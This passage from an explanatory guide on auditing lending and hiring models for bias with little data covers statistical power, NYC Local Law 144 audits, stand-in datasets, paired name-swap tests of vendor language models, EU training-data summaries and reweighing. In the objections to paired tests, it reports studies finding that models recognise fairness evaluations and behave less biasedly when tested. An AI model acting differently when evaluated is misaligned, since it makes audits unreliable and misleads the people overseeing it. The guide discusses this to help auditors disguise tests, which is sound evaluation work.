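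Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Seven racial groups and two sexes make 14 combinations, so an auditor who compares the best-treated one with each of the others makes 13 comparisons. If the model treated everyone equally and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. A standard correction divides the 5% by 13, but this raises the number of people needed per group from 385 to about 680.

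A small firm can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which few combinations matter most. Merging small groups also helps, but the merged figure can hide a group that does badly.

### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods combine the firm's own data with prior information about what the answer is likely to be. Suppose that at other banks using the same model, about half of the women in group B get approved. The auditor can treat this as if it were a certain number of extra applicants, half of them approved. With a weight of 20, the estimate for the eight women becomes:

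(2 + 10) / (8 + 20) ≈ 43%

The interval narrows to about 25% to 61%, but the result depends heavily on the weight. The estimate would be 35% with a weight of 5 and 48% with a weight of 100, compared with 25% from the bank's own data.

A hierarchical model uses the data to set the weight on a small group's own figure. It estimates the rates of all the groups or banks together, along with how much they vary. It pulls the small group's estimate strongly towards the others if the rates are similar, but only slightly if they differ widely. Three banks provide little information about how much banks vary, so the result still depends heavily on the auditor's assumptions.

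This approach assumes that the small group resembles the other groups whose data it uses. If the bank really approves only 25% of these women, the method will understate the problem, and audits are done partly to find such exceptions. The firm should report the raw counts next to the adjusted estimate and show the result for several weights.

Another Bayesian method helps when few outcomes are known. A bank may have scored 400 people in group B but know the repayment outcomes of only 40. The auditor can use those 40 to estimate how likely a person with a given score is to repay, then apply the estimates to the other 360. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), Ji, Smyth and Steyvers did this separately for each group and estimated disparities more accurately than they could from the known outcomes alone.

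The method works if people with known outcomes are like people with the same score whose outcomes are unknown. In lending this is doubtful, since the bank sees repayments only from people it approved. The extra records don't improve the estimate of the statistical parity difference, which doesn't depend on outcomes.

### Pooled records under New York City's hiring law

New York City has written rules on borrowing data for an audit. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This is the disparate impact ratio, measured against the group with the highest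 selection rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, which can come from several employers. Test data, which the rules define as any other data, are a fallback. The rules give three examples of what an employer may use.

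| Employer's situation | Own records alone | Records pooled with other employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it for six months and has too few records | Not sufficient | Allowed if it contributes its own | Allowed |
| Has used it for three years and has enough records | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its own | Not allowed |

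Under the rules, an employer has enough records if they support a "statistically significant" audit, but the rules do not define that phrase. It is an odd phrase because significance describes a result, not a dataset. A tool that treated everyone equally would rarely produce a significant difference, however many people it assessed. A more useful test is whether there are enough records to detect a gap of a stated size, such as 10 points, with 80% power.

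The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This cut-off is poorly suited because an estimate's precision depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate.

In one of DCWP's examples, by contrast, an employer with 168 applicants reports ratios for two groups of four people, because each group makes up 2.4% of the data. Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, compared with two of the four women, so a difference of one person produces ratios of 1.00 and 0.67.

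Comparing every group with the most selected group makes this worse, since that group may just have been lucky. The 168 applicants fall into 14 combinations of race and sex, an average of 12 people each. If every group had exactly 12 people, each with a 50% chance of scoring above the median, the luckiest group would typically have nine people above the median and the unluckiest three. That is a ratio of 0.33, the same as the lowest ratio in the city's example.

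Before using the tool, the employer must publish:

- the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group
- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown
- for any group left out of the ratios, the reason, the number of people and their rate
- for test data, why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data were generated and obtained.

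The rules don't require a selection rate for people whose race or sex is unknown, even though there can be many of them. In another of DCWP's examples, there are 250 such people, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. An article published by the ACLU of Florida reports that several real audits were missing a lot of data on candidates.

The rules make it fairly practical for a small vendor to pool its clients' records. The vendor can collect the records and pass them to one auditor, and each client that contributed can rely on the same audit. The vendor cannot do the audit itself, because the auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the vendor.

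### What auditors and officials found

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law during its first six months. Auditors could calculate the ratios easily but had trouble getting the data, because the law binds employers while the vendor often controls the records. One auditor called vendors one of the biggest obstacles and described having to be aggressive to get data from them. Two others mentioned non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors. A vendor can remove this obstacle by allowing audits in its standard contract.

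Auditors could also choose records quite freely. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows" that gave excellent results. Some clients had not recorded sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male. Others estimated race or sex from names, although the city's rules forbid this. Such errors spread when employers pool their records, and an employer that relies on the pooled result may be unable to detect them.

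The interviews cover only the early months, and some of the researchers had publicly commented on the draft rules. But an audit software company reports related difficulties. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements and data reliability among the problems that lawmakers elsewhere should address.

Few employers have published audits. Groves and colleagues found 19 audits, five of them from vendors that had no duty to publish. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under it.

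The New York State Comptroller published the main official review of Local Law 144 enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review provides little information about the many employers that published nothing.

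Complaints could not replace inspections. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

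Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised better reviews of published audits but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It argued there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that rarely looks for violations would have little evidence either way.

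Enforcement may become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and it has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The rules on data seem likely to stay the same for now, since DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no change to them.

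### What pooling hides about one employer

Pooling employers' records reduces sampling error, but the result is an average that may not match any one employer. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) points out that one employer may interview everyone who scores above five, while another considers only those who score nine or more. Some employers also adapt the tool with their own data.

Suppose two such employers each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

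| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer that interviews people scoring above 5 | 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| Employer that interviews people scoring 9 or more | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Both together | 50% | 41% | 0.82 |

The pooled ratio is above 0.8, even though the stricter employer selects members of group B at half the rate of group A. If the auditor used only the share of each group scoring above the median, as the city's rules require for scores, the result would not describe either employer's decisions.

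Pooling can also create a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 80% of applicants from every group and another selects 20%. If 300 members of group A and 100 of group B apply to the first, and 100 of group A and 300 of group B apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 65% for A and 35% for B. The ratio is 0.54, even though each employer selects both groups at the same rate.

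New York's rules set no minimum for how much data an employer must contribute to the pool. An employer with 50 applicants could rely on an audit of 100,000 applicants, and its own decisions would barely affect the result. That may be reasonable if the employer uses the tool exactly as the others do, but no one can tell from the pooled figure whether it does.

The loan-scoring firm can avoid the false disparity in the second example by keeping each bank's data separate. It can ask every bank for the same small table of applicants and approvals by group, along with the bank's cut-off and model version. It can then calculate the gap within each bank and average the gaps. If six banks each had 400 applicants from one group and 40 from the other, and all used the model in the same way, the average would have about 80% power to detect a gap of 10 percentage points.

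The firm should also check whether the gaps differ between banks by more than chance would explain. With 40 people in group B at each bank, this check will detect only large differences, so knowing that two banks use different cut-offs may be more informative than comparing their results. A hierarchical model can estimate the gap at each bank while also using data from the others. If the banks do not want to reveal their counts to the firm, encrypted addition can produce the total, but the firm will not see the separate figures it needs for these checks.

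### Public and purchased datasets

If no client can supply enough records, the firm can run its model on records from a public or purchased dataset. The results show how the model treats the people in that dataset, and the firm has to judge whether its clients' applicants are similar to them.

Well-known public datasets are often a poor match for current applicants. The Adult data come from a census survey in 1994, when $50,000 was worth roughly $110,000 in today's money, so a current loan model would treat most of these people as poorer than they were. The German Credit data describe loans from the 1970s. Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that most researchers had used an incorrect code list for these data. One code covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so researchers can't tell the sex of borrowers with that code.

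More recent data can still lack columns that the model needs. The US government publishes millions of mortgage applications with the applicant's race, sex and income, but leaves out credit scores. A model that needs credit scores cannot run on these records unless the firm invents them, and the measured disparity would then depend partly on the invented scores.

Even recent and complete data may give wrong results if it comes from a different population. In tests by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, real data from other states gave badly wrong estimates of a Californian income model's disparities because the people differed, even though the columns and definitions were the same.

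The firm can make several checks before it relies on a stand-in:

1. Compare definitions, such as whether income is before or after tax, whether it covers one person or a household, and how the data holder recorded race.
2. Ask the bank how many applicants it has in each band of income, age and occupation, and compare these with the public data. If the bank records the protected attribute, make the comparison within each group.
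3. Compare the model's scores. If it approves 56% of the bank's applicants and 80% of the people in the public data, the two populations differ in ways that matter to the model.
4. Ask a bank employee to train a simple model to tell the bank's records from the public ones. If it does much better than guessing, the columns it relies on show where the datasets differ.

The firm can correct some differences by weighting. Suppose the public dataset has 800 office workers and 200 manual workers, while half of the bank's applicants do manual work. The firm can count each manual worker as 2.5 people and each office worker as 0.625. Manual workers then make up half of the weighted total, but the 1,000 records give only about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot correct for anything the bank has not measured. If manual workers in the public data have more savings than those who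 apply to the bank, the result will still be wrong.

A firm that buys demographic data should ask how and when the seller obtained each protected attribute, and whether the licence and the consent of the people in the data cover an audit. Data brokers often estimate race from names and addresses, so the data they sell may contain errors from that method.

A paid survey panel may be a better purchase because the firm can recruit 385 people from each group, which avoids the problem of small groups. The firm can ask for their race and the details a loan application requires, then score them with its model. But people who answer surveys for money may differ from people who want a loan, and they may report their finances less carefully because no loan depends on their answers.

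Even a few real applicants provide one more check on the stand-in. If the stand-in gives a gap of −35 points and the bank's 40 applicants from group B give an interval from −26 to +6, the stand-in is probably a poor match. Gaps of −20 and 0 would both pass, because 40 applicants are too few to tell them apart.

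## Testing a bought model whose training data are secret

A firm without usable records can write its own test applications and see how the model responds. This works best for models whose inputs include names, letters or other text that can reveal a person's group.

Suppose the loan-scoring firm replaces its own model with another company's language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. The firm sends it whole applications over the internet, and the model answers "approve" or "deny". The firm cannot see the training data or the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's answers.

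Without access to a model's training data, a firm can measure a disparity but cannot trace its cause. The model might reject people with certain names because its training text described them unfavourably or rarely mentioned them, or because of how the vendor later adjusted the model, and any of these causes could produce the same decisions.

### How to run a paired test

In a paired test, an auditor gives a model two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the outputs. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them matching résumés under different names.

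The firm starts by choosing a signal of group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect. The signal should be one that will occur in real use, because signals for the same group can give conflicting results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names made little difference on average, while dialect and explicit labels often did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

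If the signal is a name, the firm should use many names for each group, since a single name may have associations of its own. It should also change one signal at a time to learn which one matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. The male versions got estimates 1% to 3% higher on average, but they also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés, names, titles and pronouns explained at most about three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

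Next, the firm writes applications that resemble real ones. Many should be borderline cases, because a very strong or very weak application will probably get the same decision under any name. The firm should use the same instructions and settings as in its product, and test applications one at a time if the product assesses them that way.

The firm then sends each version several times and uses the most common decision, because language models can answer the same request differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of six models that changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of exact repeats. The firm should measure this rate for its own model, because otherwise it might mistake random changes for an effect of the name.

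A paired test would not have suited the firm's original model, which used only income, occupation, savings and debts. Changing any of these would also change how likely the applicant is to repay.

### A worked example

Suppose the firm writes 500 applications and makes two versions of each, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B.

| | B version approved | B version denied |
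|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 270 | 40 |
| A version denied | 20 | 170 |

The model approves 310 of the A versions (62%) and 290 of the B versions (58%), a gap of 4 percentage points. The decisions match in 440 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 60, of which 40 favour A and 20 favour B.

Some of those 60 pairs probably differ only because the model's answers vary at random. But random changes should favour A and B about equally often, like tosses of a coin, so they would usually produce a split close to 30 and 30. McNemar's test measures how unusual the actual split is:

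(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 361 / 60 ≈ 6.0

If names made no difference, chance would produce a result of 6.0 or more in about 1.4% of tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 to 7 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the firm had compared 500 real applicants from each group and found the same approval rates, the interval would have been −2 to +10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4 points, it would need about 2,350 real applicants per group, but only about 590 pairs like these. Paired tests are also cheap. *AgentFairBench*, a set of them for hiring, lending and medical triage, costs less than $10 per model to run, according to Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026).

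Counting repeats as new pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the firm sends 100 applications under five pairs of names each, it does not have 500 independent pairs. Comparing many groups can also mislead the firm if it doesn't allow for the spread that chance produces. Morla and colleagues proved that the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups will be about 2.25 times the typical difference between two identical runs, even if the model treats every group alike. In an earlier draft, they interpreted a ratio of 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

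The 4-point gap measures the effect of the name alone, not the statistical parity difference among real applicants. A model could ignore names completely and still approve far fewer people in group B because they have lower incomes. The four-fifths rule is also unsuitable here. The ratio of 58% to 62% is 0.94, well above 0.8, but the applications differ only in the name, so there is no legitimate reason for any gap.

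### Recent tests in hiring, lending and health

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would invite made-up candidates to a phone interview for real US jobs. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or white Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, invited only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points.

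A test on mortgages found much larger gaps in the other direction. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They ran each application through four small open models twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models denied the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

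When a model denied both versions, it usually listed more reasons for denying the one with the original neighbourhood. This happened even with Mistral 7B, which denied the two versions at almost the same rate. A firm whose product explains its decisions should therefore compare the explanations as well as the denial rates.

These results may not apply to a typical lender, because the requests stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which a lender could leave out. The models are also much weaker than the best ones now available.

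Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in both studies, but it favoured Black-sounding names in hiring and was harsher on Black neighbourhoods in lending. A vendor's reassuring result for hiring is therefore little evidence that a model will be fair in lending.

In health, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 descriptions of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings were nearly identical across groups, but the results for opioids were less certain. An initial study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

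*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a bigger study, in which Omar and colleagues found large differences. They had nine models assess 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times as often for patients labelled as LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. This study does not necessarily conflict with the smaller one, because the two tested different decisions and largely different groups.

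### Objections to paired tests

Names can signal class as well as race. When Morla and colleagues checked what models inferred from the names in their test, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred also varied with race. A gap between names therefore doesn't prove that the model responds to race itself. The gap still harms people with those names, so the firm has reason to fix it whatever the cause. The firm can investigate further by comparing names that suggest different classes within the same racial group.

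Tests with made-up applications may also miss biases that appear in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they gave models a résumé and simple instructions. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

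The best remedy is to run the test on real applications. A bank employee could use a script to replace the names, send both versions through the product, and give the firm only the four counts in the table. The bank would not need to know anyone's race. But the script would have to remove or match other clues to race, since Karvonen and Marks found that naming a historically Black college could be enough to change decisions.

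A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. When the requests in a prompt differed only in the names, the models mostly divided the money equally, and the gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also described different situations, which disguised the test, the gap was $121. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias.

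The firm can make the model less likely to recognize the test by sending the two versions of an application in separate requests. If its product ranks several applicants together, the firm can mix applications of different quality and vary which name goes on which application. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tried this on five current models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. When asked what a request was for, the models described it as a fairness test 89% of the time if the applications were identical and 2% of the time if they were disguised.

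Even Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised tests showed no clear bias in hiring, lending or medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, although the lending test could have missed a small effect. The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their names, and whoever came first had a small advantage. The firm should therefore shuffle the order in any ranking test.

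Finally, the vendor may change the model after the test, which can also change its bias. Among OpenAI's models, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-sounding names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black-sounding ones, and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap. Results can also depend on the model's settings. In Young and Matthews' study, the share of responses that gave the same reference patients the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

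The firm can use a fixed version of the model if the vendor offers one, and repeat the test whenever the version, instructions or settings change. It should also repeat the test on a schedule, in case the vendor changes the model without telling anyone. Keeping the applications private prevents the vendor from training the model on published copies of them.

### What to ask the vendor

The firm should ask the vendor for its own bias evaluations before signing a contract. Many large vendors publish some results in a report with each model. The firm needs to know which version the vendor tested, on what decisions, for which groups and with how many cases. A finding of no bias is weak evidence if the test used only 50 pairs of cases.

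Even a good evaluation by the vendor does not replace the firm's own test. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall effect of names on résumé scores, but possible effects for some combinations of model and job. It recommends testing the model together with the decision rule for the specific job.

| Contract term | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|
| A fixed model version and notice before the vendor retires it | The firm has time to test the replacement |
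| Permission to run bias tests and share the results with clients | Some vendors restrict testing or publication |
| Answers about the training data, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary | The vendor may be willing to disclose more privately than in public |
| A ban on training with the firm's requests | It protects applicants' data and keeps the test private |
| A duty to investigate disparities the firm reports | Only the vendor can look for causes in the training data |

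A firm of 12 people may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. It can still compare vendors on these points, or ask a client bank with more bargaining power to negotiate with the vendor.

In the EU, the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to give companies that build products on them documentation of the type and origin of the training data and how the data were selected and cleaned. Providers must also document their methods for detecting bias in the data, but they have to share this only with regulators that request it. Many open-source models are exempt from both duties.

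A firm that does not get adequate documentation for a general-purpose model can complain to the EU's AI Office through a channel for companies that build on such models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

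### The EU's public summaries of training content

Anyone can look up a general-purpose model's public summary of training content, which the AI Act requires providers to publish. The duty does not cover a specialised credit-scoring model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the official template. It has three sections:

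- general information about the provider, the model and the types of training data
- data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data
- how the provider dealt with copyright and removed illegal content.

The duty took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and few companies complied early. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

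Enforcement seems to have led developers to publish more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August, and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. The tracker also listed 46 models that apparently should have had a summary but did not, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Most of the summaries contain little detail. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it scraped. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which version. Some wording was too vague to be informative, such as a statement that a provider "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find, and some did not make clear which models they covered.

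The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. In December, GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 had a C and a D+. The best grades went to smaller European projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The lab mainly assesses whether people can use a summary to enforce their rights, such as copyright, so a good grade does not mean the summary helps with a bias audit.

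The template limits what a buyer can learn. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the official guidance recognises preventing discrimination as a legitimate reason to want this information. However, the template requires only broad ranges for the size of the data, whereas Open Future had proposed precise figures. Even a complete list of sources would not show how the training text described different groups or whether it contained biased lending decisions.

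For the loan-scoring firm, the most useful part is probably the section on user data, which may show whether the vendor trains its models on customers' requests. The firm can also use the list of public datasets to avoid testing the model on records it may have learned from. But the model may still have trained on a dataset that is not on the list, because copies may be on websites that the provider scraped.

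The summaries may improve under pressure from regulators. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker cites a news report that the office is also investigating whether the summaries comply with the law.

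## Reducing bias with incomplete data

Once the loan-scoring firm has found a disparity, the corrections it can choose from depend on who has recorded the protected attribute and when they may use it.

| Where the protected attribute is available | Correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| On every training record | Reweighing | It can move errors to another group |
| On every new application | A separate cut-off for each group | It is often illegal in the US |
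| Only in the bank's audit data | Choosing the least biased of several models | The winner may just have been lucky |
| Only as an estimate | Any of the above, with estimated groups | Wrong labels can weaken or reverse the correction |
| Nowhere | Training that protects the worst-served records | It may protect faulty records instead of a disadvantaged group |

### Reweighing the training records

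Reweighing (also called reweighting) removes the link between group and outcome in the training data by giving each record a weight:

share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome / share of people with both

Suppose the firm trains a new model on the bank's decisions in the original example. Group B makes up 40% of applicants, and the bank approved 56% of all applicants. If group and approval were unrelated, approved applicants from B would make up 0.40 × 0.56 = 22.4% of all applicants. They actually make up 20%, so each approved member of B gets a weight of 22.4 / 20 = 1.12.

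| | Records | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 360 | 0.93 | 336 |
| A, rejected | 240 | 1.10 | 264 |
| B, approved | 200 | 1.12 | 224 |
| B, rejected | 200 | 0.88 | 176 |

The approval rate in the weighted data is 56% in both groups. The firm needs to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, but the model does not need this as an input, so the bank does not have to collect it from new applicants.

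Weights become unstable in small groups. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that two yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no outcome already require eight weights. The small bank approved 2 of the 8 women in group B and 59% of all applicants, so each of the two approved women would get a weight of about 2.4. Those two women would be the model's only examples of creditworthy women in group B.

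Reweighing can also harm a group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets in which the recorded outcomes were correct and the groups really differed. The table shows how it changed the share of true cases the model missed when one group made up 20% of the data.

| True rate in the smaller group | True rate in the larger group | Change for the smaller group | Change for the larger group |
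|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10% | −11.2 points | +2.0 points |
| 13.5% | 10% | +6.1 points | −2.1 points |

Reweighing pulls both groups' predictions towards the overall rate. The larger group contributes more to that rate, so the smaller group's predictions move further. In the second row, about three quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to reveal these extra missed cases.

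The loan example resembles the first row, because group B is smaller and has the lower approval rate. Reweighing should therefore help B more than it harms A. Whether this is fair depends on why B's approval rate is lower. If the bank wrongly rejected members of B, reweighing partly corrects its mistakes, but if the groups really differ in how often they repay, it makes the model's predictions less accurate. Ionescu and colleagues also gave their models the group as an input, which many lenders would not do, and they warn that the effects may differ without it.

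### Separate cut-offs for each group

If the bank knows each applicant's group when it makes a decision, it can change the cut-off scores without changing the model. In the original example, the bank approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70% in group B. It could lower B's cut-off until it approves 192 of that group's 240 creditworthy applicants, which is also 80%. A lower cut-off also approves more applicants who will not repay. If there are 16 of them, B's false positive rate rises from 20% to 30%, while A's stays at 20%.

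Equalising both rates usually requires making some decisions at random. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) analyses the standard method, which gives each combination of group and original decision a probability of final approval. Two applicants from the same group with the same score could then get different answers, which a bank would struggle to explain to the one it rejected.

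This method can also equalize the groups by giving everyone worse predictions. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied it to four prediction tasks based on US census survey data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. When the method narrowed a gap between races or sexes, accuracy stayed within one point of an ordinary model's in only 1.7% of cases.

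Using separate cut-offs for different groups carries the highest legal risk in US hiring, where the U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In US lending, separate cut-offs by race or sex would treat applicants differently because of a protected attribute, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids. Special purpose credit programmes, which can serve disadvantaged groups, have been one exception. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the rule in force since 21 July adds conditions and limits to these programmes.

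According to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), an algorithm that favours a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal in the US but easier to justify in the EU. For ethnicity, however, a one-time reweighing fits the deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act better than cut-offs that need every new applicant's ethnicity.

### Choosing between several models

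A firm that cannot see protected attributes can still train several models and have the bank measure the disparity of each. US lenders have long used a version of this method. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors working on lending discrimination. Most lenders described in the interviews remove one input at a time, retrain the model, and check whether the disparity shrinks without much loss of accuracy. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best one.

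Lenders prefer this partly because they believe that using race or sex to build a model, even to make it fairer, could count as illegal discrimination. Many therefore let only a separate compliance team see protected attributes, as Andrus and colleagues also found. One lender gives its modellers a tool that reports disparities without revealing anyone's race, and limits how often they can use it so they cannot work out the underlying data.

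The loan-scoring firm could copy this arrangement by training ten versions of its model, for example without postcode-related inputs or with different settings, and sending them to the bank with a script. The bank would return counts of approvals and repayments by group for each version. The firm and the bank should agree in advance how much accuracy they would give up, since this often caused conflict among the people Black and colleagues interviewed. One vendor described modellers who objected to a 0.000001 change in an accuracy measure. Another pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by several percent before retraining them, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

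### Correcting with estimated groups

If the bank has only estimates of race, errors in those estimates carry over into the correction. The next table shows the results of reweighing the original example with three sets of labels. In the second row, the bank mislabels 20% of each group at random. In the third, it asks applicants for their group and assumes that everyone who doesn't answer belongs to A. This labels all of A's members correctly, but only 180 of the 200 approved members of B and 100 of the 200 rejected ones answer.

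| Labels | Approval gap the bank sees | True gap after reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | A ahead by 10 points | None |
| 20% wrong at random | A ahead by 6 points | A ahead by 6.5 points |
| Rejected members of B often missing | B ahead by 12 points | A ahead by 18 points |

Random errors make the groups look more alike than they are, so the correction is too weak. Errors related to the decision can make the disadvantaged group look favoured, and the correction then widens the true gap.

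Awasthi and colleagues proved a similar result for the method that equalises true and false positive rates. Even when some group labels are wrong, the method never increases bias if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same group and true outcome, labelling errors must be unrelated to the model's decisions. Second, the two groups' labelling error rates must add up to no more than 100%. If either condition fails, the method can increase bias. The proof also assumes that the bank knows each person's true group when it applies the correction, but a bank that relies on estimates does not know this.

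The condition on errors is harder to meet. Estimates based on surname and neighbourhood can violate it, because a neighbourhood's wealth is related to both the estimate and the loan decision. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that treating estimated groups equally does not guarantee equal treatment of the true groups.

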